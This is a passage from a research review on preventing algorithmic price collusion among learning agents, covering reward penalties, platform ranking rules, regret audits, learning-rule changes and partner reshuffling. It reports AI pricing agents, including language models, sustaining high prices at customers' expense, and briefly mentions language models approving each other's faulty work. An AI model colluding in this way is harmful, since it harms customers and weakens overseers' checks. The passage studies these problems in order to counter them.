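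In the experiments, CURB worked with weights of 0.2 and 0.5. Sivachandran and Paleja divided all profits by the monopoly profit, which is about 0.34 in the standard test market. A seller's profit there ranges from about 0.09 to 0.43, so dividing by the monopoly profit makes the payoff range close to 1, and we can compare their weights directly with the thresholds.

| Punishment | Loss in payoff ranges | Minimum difference | Penalty weight must exceed |
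|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss after a one-round cut, as measured by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 0.6 | 0.03 | 32 |
| The example above | 2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Competitive prices forever instead of monopoly prices | 6.5 | 0.33 | 3 |

Even for the harshest of these punishments, the threshold is about six times the largest weight in the experiments. A smaller penalty can work because the proof covers the worst case, in which an agent that gives up retaliation loses the whole payoff range in every round. But the experiments do not test the theorem, because they succeeded outside its conditions.

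The proof also seems to have a gap. *D* reflects the agent's behaviour as a whole, so in any one round the agent receives the same penalty whichever price it chooses. At a settled policy, the penalty lowers all of the agent's estimates equally and leaves the ranking of prices unchanged, as Sivachandran and Paleja themselves show. They then rule out the retaliating policy because a policy without retaliation would earn more after penalties. But a Q-learner compares prices one at a time, so it could keep retaliating despite the penalty. The guarantee appears to require a learner that compares whole policies.

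Sivachandran and Paleja also acknowledge that removing punishment does not guarantee competitive prices, because both sellers might settle on the monopoly price whatever the other does. CURB therefore adds invented experiences, a step they call belief injection. Every 100 rounds, each agent receives five experiences in which it undercuts while its rival keeps cooperating, and it earns the profit that the demand formula gives for those prices. These experiences raise its estimate of the value of undercutting, even if the rival would retaliate.

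### How well the penalty works

In the standard market with two sellers, CURB almost eliminated collusion when the penalty weight was high enough. The profit index averaged 0.88 over 20 runs without intervention, 0.003 with a weight of 0.2 and 0.002 with a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.05 made little difference, and 0.1 reduced collusion only partly.

Both parts were necessary. At a weight of 0.2, the penalty alone only partly reduced the index, and the made-up experience alone left it near its original level. Agents given only the made-up experience probably kept learning from real retaliation that undercutting was a mistake.

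The method also worked in three other tests:

- With three sellers, a weight of 0.2 helped somewhat and 0.5 brought the index close to zero, although the theorem covers only two agents.
- In a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities instead of prices, a weight of 0.5 reduced the index to zero. It did better than giving the firms only noisy information about each other's output.
- With neural networks in place of Q-tables, every weight the researchers tried reduced collusion substantially.

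Every run started with new agents, so these results are about preventing collusion. No test applied CURB to agents that already colluded, although the "U" in its name stands for "unwinding". The penalty might have no effect on such agents. If two sellers have charged the same constant price for 500 rounds, the record contains no defection, so the program has nothing to compare and no basis for a penalty. The made-up experience would still raise their estimates for undercutting, but we don't know whether that would be enough to end the collusion.

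### If high prices do not rest on retaliation

CURB assumes that retaliation sustains collusion, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute. Chica and colleagues describe "naive collusion", in which every seller charges the high price no matter what the others did. This is generally not an equilibrium, because a seller could profit by undercutting. But *D* is 0 for these sellers, so the penalty never applies. Only the made-up experience could help end their collusion, by standing in for the deviation they never try.

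When Sivachandran and Paleja trained agents with the penalty alone at a weight of 0.5 and then forced one to cut its price, the other did not retaliate. At a weight of 0.2, the penalty alone left some collusion in place. These results are a hint that prices can stay high without retaliation, but they don't establish it because the weights differ. Measuring prices and retaliation in the same runs would settle the question. Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether CURB would detect collusion that works in some other way.

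The penalty can also discourage ordinary competition, because a seller that matches a rival's lower price changes its behaviour after a price cut, just as a retaliating seller does. This does little harm in the simulated market, where costs, demand and the competitive price never change. In a real market, sellers need to react when a rival becomes cheaper. Sellers would also have little reason to install a program that lowers their profits, so someone would have to require it.

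### Platform rules that favour cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can change sellers' incentives without access to their software, because it decides which products customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies two rules that give cheaper sellers more exposure. An earlier version (2020) describes the theory and simulations in detail.

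Under the simpler rule, price-directed prominence, customers see only the cheapest products. This pushes prices down to cost if the sellers compete, but customers can end up worse off if the sellers collude. In the standard market, the best collusive price falls from 1.93 to about 1.80 when customers see only one seller, but the lower price does not make up for the loss of choice. Results were similar with simulated Q-learners: prices fell by 7%, and so did consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. When the two products were much closer substitutes, the same rule raised consumer surplus by 35%.

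The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, makes it harder to punish a seller for cutting its price. The seller that customers see keeps its place in the next round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

Suppose that margin is 0.3. Customers see only one of the two colluding sellers, so together the sellers can earn at most 0.552 per round, and at least one of them averages 0.276 or less. That seller could slightly undercut the collusive price in the first round, win the place, and then charge 1.30 and earn 0.283 in every later round. To displace it, the rival would have to charge less than 1.00, which is below cost and below the lowest price available in the simulation. Undercutting is therefore more profitable than colluding for that seller, however patient the sellers are, so collusion is no longer an equilibrium.

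In the simulations, the rule made undercutting profitable, and its best setting lowered prices by 18% and raised consumer surplus by 25%. In that setting, 4% of customers still saw both sellers. When every customer saw only one, much of the benefit disappeared. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the flat reward the rule creates for the hidden seller, which earns nothing over a wide range of prices and so can't learn from its rewards which price is better. The gain in consumer surplus reached 50% when the programs also kept track of which seller held the place.

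In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), Brero, Lepore and colleagues let the platform learn its own rule. The platform sets a price threshold and hides every seller who charges more. It keeps each rule for 50,000 rounds while the sellers learn, then receives a reward equal to the consumer surplus over the next 30 rounds. It repeats this with new rules for 50 million rounds in total. After this training, consumer surplus was close to its maximum and well above what either rule from Johnson and colleagues achieved. Both sellers charged the lowest price that covered their costs, and customers saw both products.

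A fixed threshold just above cost is enough to achieve this, but the platform has to know the cost. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' costs after training, the fixed threshold hid every seller and consumer surplus fell to zero. A threshold that depended on current prices worked much better, if the platform had also been trained on random prices. The experiments used only two sellers with five prices each, so it is unclear how well the method would scale.

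### Whether the platform wants lower prices

Platforms also seek profit. Johnson and colleagues calculate that under the dynamic rule, with 70% of customers seeing one product, a platform that takes a share of revenue in the standard market would lose money on each customer. To break even, it would need to attract about 2% more customers for every 1% rise in consumer surplus, or 0.3% more if the products were closer substitutes.

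Later work gives examples of platforms that make things worse:

- In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023), a recommender that maximised revenue kept prices relatively high even when the sellers cared only about how many units they sold.
- Hickok (2024) simulated a platform that recommends prices to sellers' algorithms, using its private information about demand. The recommendations reduced average consumer surplus by 31%.
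- *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a platform that controls rankings and sellers that control product descriptions. Each maximises its own profit without observing the other's strategy, and together they exploit customers.

Sometimes the colluding agents are themselves platforms, with no platform above them. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) simulates competing platforms that use Q-learning and proposes adding a penalty to their learning algorithm.

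### Penalties for harming customers

A more direct approach is to charge sellers for the harm they cause. Let *C* be consumer surplus and $C_0$ its level at competitive prices. Each seller's reward becomes

$$r_i - w \max(0,\; C_0 - C)$$

where *w* is the share of the customers' loss that each seller pays.

In the standard market, consumer surplus is 0.715 at the competitive price and 0.327 at the monopoly price. Customers lose 0.39 per round from collusion, while the two sellers together gain only 0.23. If *w* is above about 0.30, each seller gets less reward at the monopoly price than by competing. But at *w* = 0.30, the sellers could still get slightly more reward than by competing if they raised prices less, with the best shared price at about 1.72. *w* has to be above about 0.45 to remove the gain from every shared price increase.

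A fixed fine would cost colluding sellers the same whether they charged 1.60 or 1.93. It may discourage them from colluding at all, but it gives them no reason to choose a lower collusive price. In Joseph Harrington's model of cartels, fixed fines leave the long-run cartel price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge reduce it.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested damages of this kind on pairs of sellers run by the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. The sellers played 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. A written warning reduced prices somewhat. Subtracting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level.

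There was little collusion to remove, since only about 5% of those runs had gone above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, which mentioned that undercutting can increase sales, the average price was below the competitive level even without intervention. The models also adapted through the text in their prompts, so the experiment does not test how damages would affect an agent whose weights are still being trained.

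### Measuring the harm

In a simulation, the designer can compute consumer surplus exactly. A regulator usually does not know the sellers' costs or what customers would have paid, so it cannot easily work out the competitive price.

The sellers' profits are a poor measure of how far their prices are above the competitive level. When Sivachandran and Paleja trained sellers under price-directed prominence and then tested them without it, the profit index was only 0.07. But one seller charged about 1.45 and the other 1.72, so their average price was still about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

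Penalising coordination itself could hurt customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers' algorithms set both prices and advertising bids. They coordinated on prices lower than competition would have produced, which benefited customers.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes auditing sellers' pricing data instead. The audit uses calibrated regret, which measures how much more a seller would have earned if it had replaced each price it used with a better one. When a seller and its rival both hold the monopoly price, each forgoes about 0.07 per round that it could gain by undercutting, so each has high regret. High regret shows that a seller is not competing as hard as it could, but it does not measure what customers lose.

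There is less evidence outside markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) finds that few studies propose ways to reduce collusion between AI systems, and that these studies cover a narrow range of economic settings. If language models approve each other's bad work, a developer could penalise them for each planted fault they let through. This would measure harm only on the planted faults, which the models might learn to recognise. Giving the models opposed rewards, as in debate, avoids having to measure harm this way but relies on the judge.

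### Changing the reward after agents have settled

The simulations of platform rules also do not show whether a new reward can end existing collusion. Johnson and colleagues started every run with new tables and full exploration. In the main experiments by Brero and colleagues, sellers began exploring again each time the platform changed its rule. A seller that had stopped exploring might never discover that undercutting had become profitable.

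A designer can change the behaviour of a Q-learner in that position by penalising what it currently does, but not by rewarding the alternative. Suppose a seller earns 0.34 per round at the monopoly price, values that price at 6.8, and has an old estimate of 6.3 for undercutting. A bonus for undercutting does nothing, because the seller never undercuts and so never receives it. A penalty of 0.03 per round on the monopoly price lowers that price's value to 6.2. The seller then tries undercutting and learns what it earns under the new rules. A penalty for harm works the same way, because the seller's current behaviour already incurs it.

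The penalty and the bonus have the same effect on a policy gradient learner if they change the difference in reward between the two actions by the same amount. Either one shortens the wait for a rare deviation only by the factor by which it raises the gain from deviating. If undercutting has a probability of 0.0001 and a gain of 0.07, the wait is about 143,000 units of time. Raising the gain to 0.7, which is more than any seller in the standard market can earn in a round, would still leave a wait of about 14,300.

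## Changing the learning rule or the partners

Some learning rules avoid the long wait for a rare deviation by estimating what the agent would have earned from actions it didn't take. Others give more weight to rare successes or account for the partner's learning. A designer can also keep the learning rule and change which agents meet.

### Learning from prices the seller did not charge

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares ordinary Q-learning, termed asynchronous, with a synchronous version that updates the estimates for all prices in the current situation. After each round, the synchronous seller calculates what each of its own possible prices would have earned against its rival's price and moves each estimate towards the corresponding amount.

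Synchronous updating, in which sellers also update their estimates for prices they didn't charge, can end collusion. In Banchio and Mantegazza's market with prices of 0.5 and 2, the two sellers got stuck at the high price because they estimated that it earned 1 and the low price 0.965, although undercutting would have earned 1.25. If they switched to synchronous updating, each seller's estimate for the low price would rise to 0.993 after one round and 1.019 after two, and both would then switch to that price. The high price earns nothing against a rival that charges 0.5, so its estimate would fall towards 0. The estimate for the low price would fall only to 0.625, so neither seller would return to the high price.

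Asker and colleagues simulated two sellers of identical products with a cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. When the sellers ignored future profit, all 100 pairs with synchronous updating reached a competitive price of 2.13 within about 105 rounds. Pairs with ordinary Q-learning needed up to 4,600 rounds to settle and ended at a median price of 8.34, with none below 5.06.

They also prove that synchronous sellers that ignore future profit can stop changing their prices only at a Nash equilibrium of the single round. If a seller kept charging a price that was not its best reply, its estimate for the best reply would eventually exceed the one for its current price, and it would switch. The argument works for any starting estimates, so it also applies to sellers that already collude. It does not guarantee that prices settle, although they did for every simulated pair.

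The method requires the seller to know its rival's price, its own cost and how customers respond to prices. Asker and colleagues therefore tried a version that needs only the seller's own cost and sales, and assumes that raising a price never increases sales. For example, a seller with a unit cost of 2 that sells one unit at a price of 5 could earn at most 6 by charging 8, so it lowers any profit estimate above 6 for that price. At a price of 4 it would earn at least 2, so it raises any estimate below 2. With this rule, no pair that ignored future profit ended above 3.84. Random exploration was much less effective at lowering prices. At the highest exploration rate the team tried, the median price was still 4.15, and some pairs ended at the monopoly price.

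Sellers have little reason to adopt synchronous updating voluntarily, so a regulator or platform might have to require it. If either seller uses it, both end up at the competitive price, whereas two ordinary Q-learners earn far more. A seller that ignores future profit therefore never does worse with ordinary Q-learning, whatever its rival uses.

### Why patient sellers can still collude

Synchronous updating is less effective when sellers can use the last round's prices to set their own and their objective includes later profit. The table shows the median prices the simulated sellers settled on.

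| Sellers | Ordinary Q-learning | Synchronous updating |
|---|---|---|
| Two, ignoring future profit | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Two, with memory and a discount factor of 0.95 | 10.00 | 6.25 |
| Three, with memory and a discount factor of 0.95 | 9.17 | 3.34 |

A seller can calculate what an untried price would have earned in the current round, but not what would have happened afterwards. It estimates later profit from old values for situations it no longer visits. In the standard test market, undercutting the monopoly price earns 0.41 in the current round and collusion is worth about 6.8 in total, so the seller prefers undercutting only if it values the situation that follows at more than about 6.7. If that estimate is just 2% below the value of collusion, the seller keeps its high price. The estimate could reflect real retaliation or a few unlucky samples from early in training.

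The rule therefore shows sellers the immediate gain from undercutting but cannot correct a mistaken belief about the price war that would follow. The version that assumes only that higher prices do not increase sales did worse with patient sellers, whose median price was 7.50.

### Delightful Policy Gradient

The modified update that Mei and Osband propose gives less weight to the rare bad actions that make a mediocre habit look good. It multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by

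$$w(a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{A(a)\,\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a)}}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $A(a)$ is the action's advantage, and $\ln(1/\pi(a))$ is its surprisal, which is large for rare actions. The function σ converts any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and the temperature η sets how sharply it does so. The weight is close to 1 for a rare action that turns out well, close to 0 for a rare action that turns out badly, and about one half for a habitual action. As the temperature approaches zero, actions with a negative advantage stop affecting the update.

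The earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 shows the effect. The next table compares how fast each logit moves under the two updates.

| Action | Probability | Ordinary policy gradient | Delightful Policy Gradient at zero temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| Second-best (the habit) | 0.94 | 0.0367 | 0.0009 |
| Worst | 0.05 | −0.0381 | −0.0019 |

The habit's logit used to rise 26 times as fast as the best action's, but now the best action's rises slightly faster. At a temperature of 1, the habit's logit would still rise about five times as fast as the best action's. Mei and Osband prove that the best action gains on the habit at any temperature, but only if the policy is close enough to the corner and the best action has a large enough share of the remaining probability.

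For zero temperature, they also limit how long the escape takes. Within a time of at most

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{habit})}{\pi_0(\text{best})}$$

the best action becomes as likely as the habit, or the policy leaves the region near the corner. *K* is the number of actions, Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the habit, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial probability of doing anything other than the habit. The logarithm grows slowly, by only about 2.3 when the best action becomes ten times rarer relative to the habit.

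But $\varepsilon_0$ is in the denominator, so the bound becomes very long for a seller that rarely departs from its usual price. The two-action case confirms that the method, though it prevents self-trapping, does not shorten the wait for a deviation that is simply rare. If undercutting earns $g$ more than the habit and has probability $p$, its logit gains on the habit's at a rate of $2p(1-p)g$ under the ordinary gradient and $2p(1-p)^2g$ under the modified one at zero temperature. At $p = 0.0001$, the two rates are practically the same. With only two actions, no worse alternative reinforces the habit, so the method has nothing to suppress.

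Mei and Osband also prove that, at zero temperature, the method eventually reaches the best policy for a single agent with exact gradients and a separate logit for every action in every situation. They construct an example showing that the method can get stuck at a worse policy if situations share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In their image-classification test, however, a small neural network recovered from bad starting policies faster with this method than with the ordinary gradient.

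These results are for one learner in an environment that does not react to it, so we cannot infer from them how two colluding agents would behave. If retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, the method would suppress undercutting. The method would have no effect if every answer earned the same reward.

### Learning rules and audits based on regret

Regret measures what an agent would have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same, so it leaves out any later reaction by a rival. A seller that holds the monopoly price therefore has high regret even if undercutting would have started a price war. If its learning rule drives this regret towards zero, the seller has to abandon the monopoly price. Such a rule can end collusion whether retaliation sustains it or the seller has never tried a lower price.

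How well a low-regret learning rule works depends on which alternatives regret is measured against. Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's total earnings with what the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, compares each price the seller charged with the best replacement for it in the rounds where it was used. Suppose customers buy one unit per round from the cheaper seller, costs are zero and prices are whole numbers. The rival charges 10 in half the rounds and 4 in the other half, and the seller knows which is coming. The seller charges 8 against 10 and 3 against 4, earning an average of 5.5 per round.

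No single price would have done better, because always charging 9 earns 4.5 and always charging 3 earns 3. The seller therefore has no best-in-hindsight regret. But replacing every 8 with a 9 would have raised its average to 6, so its calibrated regret is 0.5.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed the first version of the audit based on calibrated regret. In each round, the seller's program records the price it charged, the sales it made and the probability it gave to every price. The regulator uses these probabilities to estimate what the other prices would have earned, and checks whether the seller's regret is low. The test concerns one seller at a time, so an honest seller can pass whatever its rivals do. Sellers may also respond to information they have in common, so hotels in a business district can all charge more during the week without failing.

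This first version requires the program to charge every price with some probability, which sellers may not want to do. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops that requirement. For prices the seller never charged, the refined audit assumes the highest regret consistent with the data.

A seller can pass the audit despite charging too much if the regulator does not know its costs. In the standard test market, a seller with a cost of about 1.53 would maximise its profit by charging the monopoly price when its rival does the same. The real cost is 1, but a regulator that could not rule out 1.53 would have to accept the price as competitive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* reports the same problem with Q-learners that had reached high prices in simulations. Their regret was high when the auditor used a narrow, accurate range of costs, but low when the range extended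 far enough above the true cost.

An audit gives the seller a reason to use a different program, but it doesn't change the program itself. Another proposal adds a "pricing wrapper" that adjusts the existing program's prices so that the two together have low regret. This could end collusion without replacing the program.

### High prices against a no-regret learner

If both sellers' calibrated regret goes to zero, average prices converge to the competitive level, but one such seller is not enough. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market where the first seller adopts a no-regret rule, meaning one whose average best-in-hindsight regret goes to zero, and the second then chooses a pricing policy in response. They prove that if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a constant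 fraction of the monopoly revenue.

An example shows how the second seller can achieve this without reacting to its rival at all. Customers buy one unit from the cheaper seller, costs are zero and the monopoly price is 1. In each round, the second seller draws a random price from the same distribution, in which the chance of a price of at least *x* is

$$\frac{1}{e\,x} \quad \text{for } x \text{ between } \frac{1}{e} \text{ and } 1$$

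The first seller then earns about 0.37 on average at any price *x* in this range, because *x* times $1/(ex)$ is always $1/e$. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the best choice, and a no-regret learner ends up charging it. The first seller makes the sale in the 37% of rounds when the second charges 1, and the second makes it at a lower price in the other rounds. Each earns about 0.37 per round, so customers pay about 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have driven the price close to zero.

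Numerical evidence from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggests that prices reach at least 0.74 of the monopoly level, though they can prove only smaller fractions in general. They also prove that if the first seller's rule has no calibrated regret, some fixed distribution for the second seller makes the arrangement a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller gains by installing a different program.

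Neither program contains a rule for punishing the other, but the first seller, the learner, sets prices that depend on what its rival does over time. If the second seller started charging just below 1 in every round, it would earn nearly 1 for a while, and then the learner would lower its prices too. The learner's ordinary adaptation gives the second seller a reason to keep its prices high. Economists who require an explicit reward-punishment scheme would not call this collusion, though both sellers gain at their customers' expense.

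The second seller would fail an audit of its regret, because a price just below 1 would have earned much more against the prices the first seller charged. A rule that audited only the first seller would miss this. Testing both sellers for best-in-hindsight regret would not be strict enough either. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* constructs a market in which one seller steers a common type of no-regret learner to high prices for a constant share of rounds, while both sellers' best-in-hindsight regret goes to zero. The paper therefore calls for a test of calibrated regret instead.

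### Anticipating how the other agent will learn

The second seller in that market profits from the way its rival learns. Opponent shaping builds this idea into the learning rule. The best-known method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), assumes that the other agent will take a gradient step of size α. If each agent has one parameter, agent 1 follows

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1 \partial \theta_2}$$

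where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the agents' expected rewards and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ their parameters. The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2 by how much agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

In a pricing market, this extra term can create collusion. Suppose two sellers in the standard test market have no memory and adjust their prices by this rule. At the competitive price of 1.47, the ordinary gradient is zero. But if one seller raises its price, the other can profit by raising its own, which in turn benefits the first. The extra term is therefore positive, and both prices rise. If the sellers start at equal prices, they settle at about 1.50 when α is 0.1 and at about 1.70, halfway to the monopoly price, when α is 1. Without memory, neither seller can retaliate against a price cut. Prices rise only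 because each seller's rule takes into account how its price affects what the other learns.

Opponent shaping can also end collusion in principle, if the shaping agent's reward favours ending it. A platform could train a seller whose reward included customers' welfare and which steered its rivals towards lower prices, but an ordinary seller has no incentive to do this. As Arslan and colleagues point out, shaping also presumes that the partner stays, because an agent gains little by influencing a partner it will not meet again.

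For agents that share a reward, shaping does not necessarily lead to a better outcome. In the coordination game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the slope for the first agent's probability of choosing *a* becomes

$$(3q-1) + 3\alpha\,(3p-1)$$

If both probabilities are below one third, both parts are negative, so shaping only pushes the pair towards *b* faster.

### Letting a team decide in sequence

*Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a harsher version of this trap. Two agents each choose one of three actions. If they match, they receive 10, 5 or 1, depending on the action, and if they don't, they lose 30. If a pair had settled on the action worth 5 and each agent moved just 1% of its probability to the best action, the pair's average reward would fall to 4.31, because the losses from mismatches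 would far outweigh the gains from rare matches on the best action.

The TAD method changes the training problem so that the agents choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices. A single learner can then treat the whole sequence as its own series of decisions. In the coordination game, the second agent would learn to copy the first, because copying earns 2 after *a* and 1 after *b*, while a mismatch earns 0. Once the second agent copied reliably, the first would find that *a* earns 2 and *b* only 1, so they could switch from *b* to *a* without risking a mismatch.

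After training, TAD distils the result into separate policies by training each agent to reproduce its own part of the joint behaviour. The agents can then act at the same time again. This works if every agent sees the full situation, because each can calculate what the others will do.

Ye and colleagues prove that TAD finds the best joint policy whenever the single-agent method it uses would find the best policy for one agent. But TAD is still slow if that method is slow, so a team that nearly always chooses *b* may take a long time to learn from the few occasions when the first agent tries *a*. The proof also assumes that the agents see everything. Ye and colleagues extend TAD to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and report better results than earlier methods on video-game benchmarks.

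TAD needs a common reward, so it is no remedy for sellers with separate profits.

### Learning from help that an agent cannot see

Sometimes a team earns less than it could because its members cannot tell which actions help. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put two agents in a small grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 by opening its own door, and both earn another 1 once both doors are open. To get this shared reward, the first agent to use the key must then drop it for the other. The second agent cannot tell that anyone has dropped the key for it, and the first earns nothing extra from dropping it unless the second has already learned to use the key.

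All the standard methods that Malenfant and Richards tested did worse at opening both doors than agents that acted at random. Several methods designed for teams stopped dropping the key altogether. Adding whether an agent held the key and whether its door was open to its input did not help, but ordinary policy gradient agents succeeded much more often than random ones when their input included the action they had just taken. Their success still varied a lot between runs.

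Malenfant and Richards then added a correction term to the gradient. Like LOLA, it accounts for how the shared part of the reward depends on the other agent's changing policy. A simpler version uses only the agent's own policy, on the grounds that both agents should learn the same thing. This self-correction gave the steadiest results. LOLA reached a similar typical success rate but was less stable. An entropy bonus hardly reduced the variation.

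The derivation assumes an episode in which both doors opened, so the term can strengthen cooperation that already happens occasionally but does not help a pair that never drops the key. The method also requires the designer to separate the shared reward from the individual ones.

Malenfant and Richards found that reversing the sign of the correction made the agents compete for the key instead of leaving it for each other. They suggest that a similar mechanism could inhibit collusion, but this remedy is untested, and their agents shared a reward, whereas colluding sellers have separate profits. Reversing LOLA's extra term in the pricing market would push prices below the competitive level, so the sellers would earn less than they would by competing and would have no reason to adopt the rule.

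### Pairing colluding agents with strangers

Changing partners can reduce collusion without access to the agents' programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took trained Q-learners from 1,024 pairs, froze their policies and matched them at random with agents from other pairs. Across 2,000 new pairings, the average collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Sellers that had been charging the same price before the switch did no better when paired with each other, with an average index of 0.14. Although their prices had matched, they had no shared way of returning to that price, because a new partner led each agent into situations it had hardly ever visited. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the agents against nine scripted rivals. The average index was 0.12 against a rival that always charged the competitive price and only 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

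Other agents might keep charging high prices when they meet a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which each seller remembered only its own last price. The sellers kept colluding after a change of partner because their policies did not depend on anything the partner did.

The behaviour of frozen agents does not reliably predict what happens if learning continues. Calvano and colleagues paired their trained agents with new partners and let them keep learning. The profit index dropped from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs then partly rebuilt their coordination over tens of thousands of rounds. That is quick compared with the original training, but if sellers changed their prices once an hour, 20,000 rounds would take more than two years, and customers would pay less in the meantime.

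Asker and colleagues found a similar pattern in a market with a monopoly price of 10 and a competitive price of at most 2.57. They averaged prices over the first 10,000 rounds with a new partner.

| Ordinary Q-learners | Average price |
|---|---|
| With the original partner | 9.08 |
| With a stranger, learning switched off | 4.73 |
| With a stranger, learning switched on | 6.29 |
| With a stranger and changed demand, learning switched on | 4.76 |

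In the runs with unchanged demand, the agents that kept learning charged more than the frozen ones. They did not explore during this phase, so they could test new prices only when the ranking of their estimates changed. When demand changed as well, learning made almost no difference to the average price.

A single change of partner will therefore probably interrupt collusion only temporarily. Regular changes might stop new pairs from settling into collusion, but the agents would still be learning from a population of colluding sellers.

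### Keeping or changing partners throughout training

Arslan and colleagues trained groups of four sellers in a version of the standard test market. In half the runs, each seller kept the same partner for all 8,000 rounds. In the other half, the program reshuffled the pairs after every episode, about every 50 rounds on average. The researchers also varied whether sellers saw their rivals' prices and whether they could send messages. Each seller had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table effectively set the price.

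The team registered its hypotheses and method of analysis before the main runs. The 40 main runs gave 20 comparisons between fixed and changing partners. Fixed partners raised the profit index, averaged over training, by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the difference was positive in all 20 comparisons. Fixed partners also raised prices by 17% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels.

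The lasting effect depended on whether the sellers could see each other's prices. With hidden prices, sellers with fixed partners still had a profit index 0.52 higher than shuffled sellers at the end of training. With visible prices, the difference shrank during training and was statistically indistinguishable from zero by the end. A platform that shuffled its sellers might therefore see little lasting benefit where prices are public. This comparison was not in the registered plan, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

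When prices were hidden and sellers had no message channel, they could not retaliate because they could not tell when their rival had undercut them. Sellers with fixed partners still raised prices, which fits the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described. The team tested that explanation with predictions made in advance, but only about half were in the right direction, so the mechanism remains uncertain.

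Having a few permanent partners instead of one may avoid most of the effect. In a follow-up with plain Q-learning tables, Arslan and colleagues compared sellers with permanent partners to sellers that changed partners. Having one permanent partner raised the profit index by 0.23, while having about three raised it by only 0.05. The interval for about three partners runs from −0.07 to 0.17, so a moderate effect is still possible.

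All the sellers started with new tables, so the experiment tests only whether reshuffling partners prevents collusion from forming. Reshuffling shortens each relationship, but it also spreads a seller's experience over three rivals, so the seller may learn less about each.

The results for language models that set prices themselves are mixed. Without any training, two Qwen2.5 models charged higher prices with a fixed partner than with changing partners, as long as the prompt left out the rival's price. When the prompt included it, the effect was inconsistent. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices with both fixed and changing partners, so reshuffling them would not have lowered prices.

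Even where changing partners works, only someone who assigns the partners can do it. A marketplace that decides which sellers compete for an order could rotate them, but two petrol stations on the same road will remain rivals for as long as both stay open.
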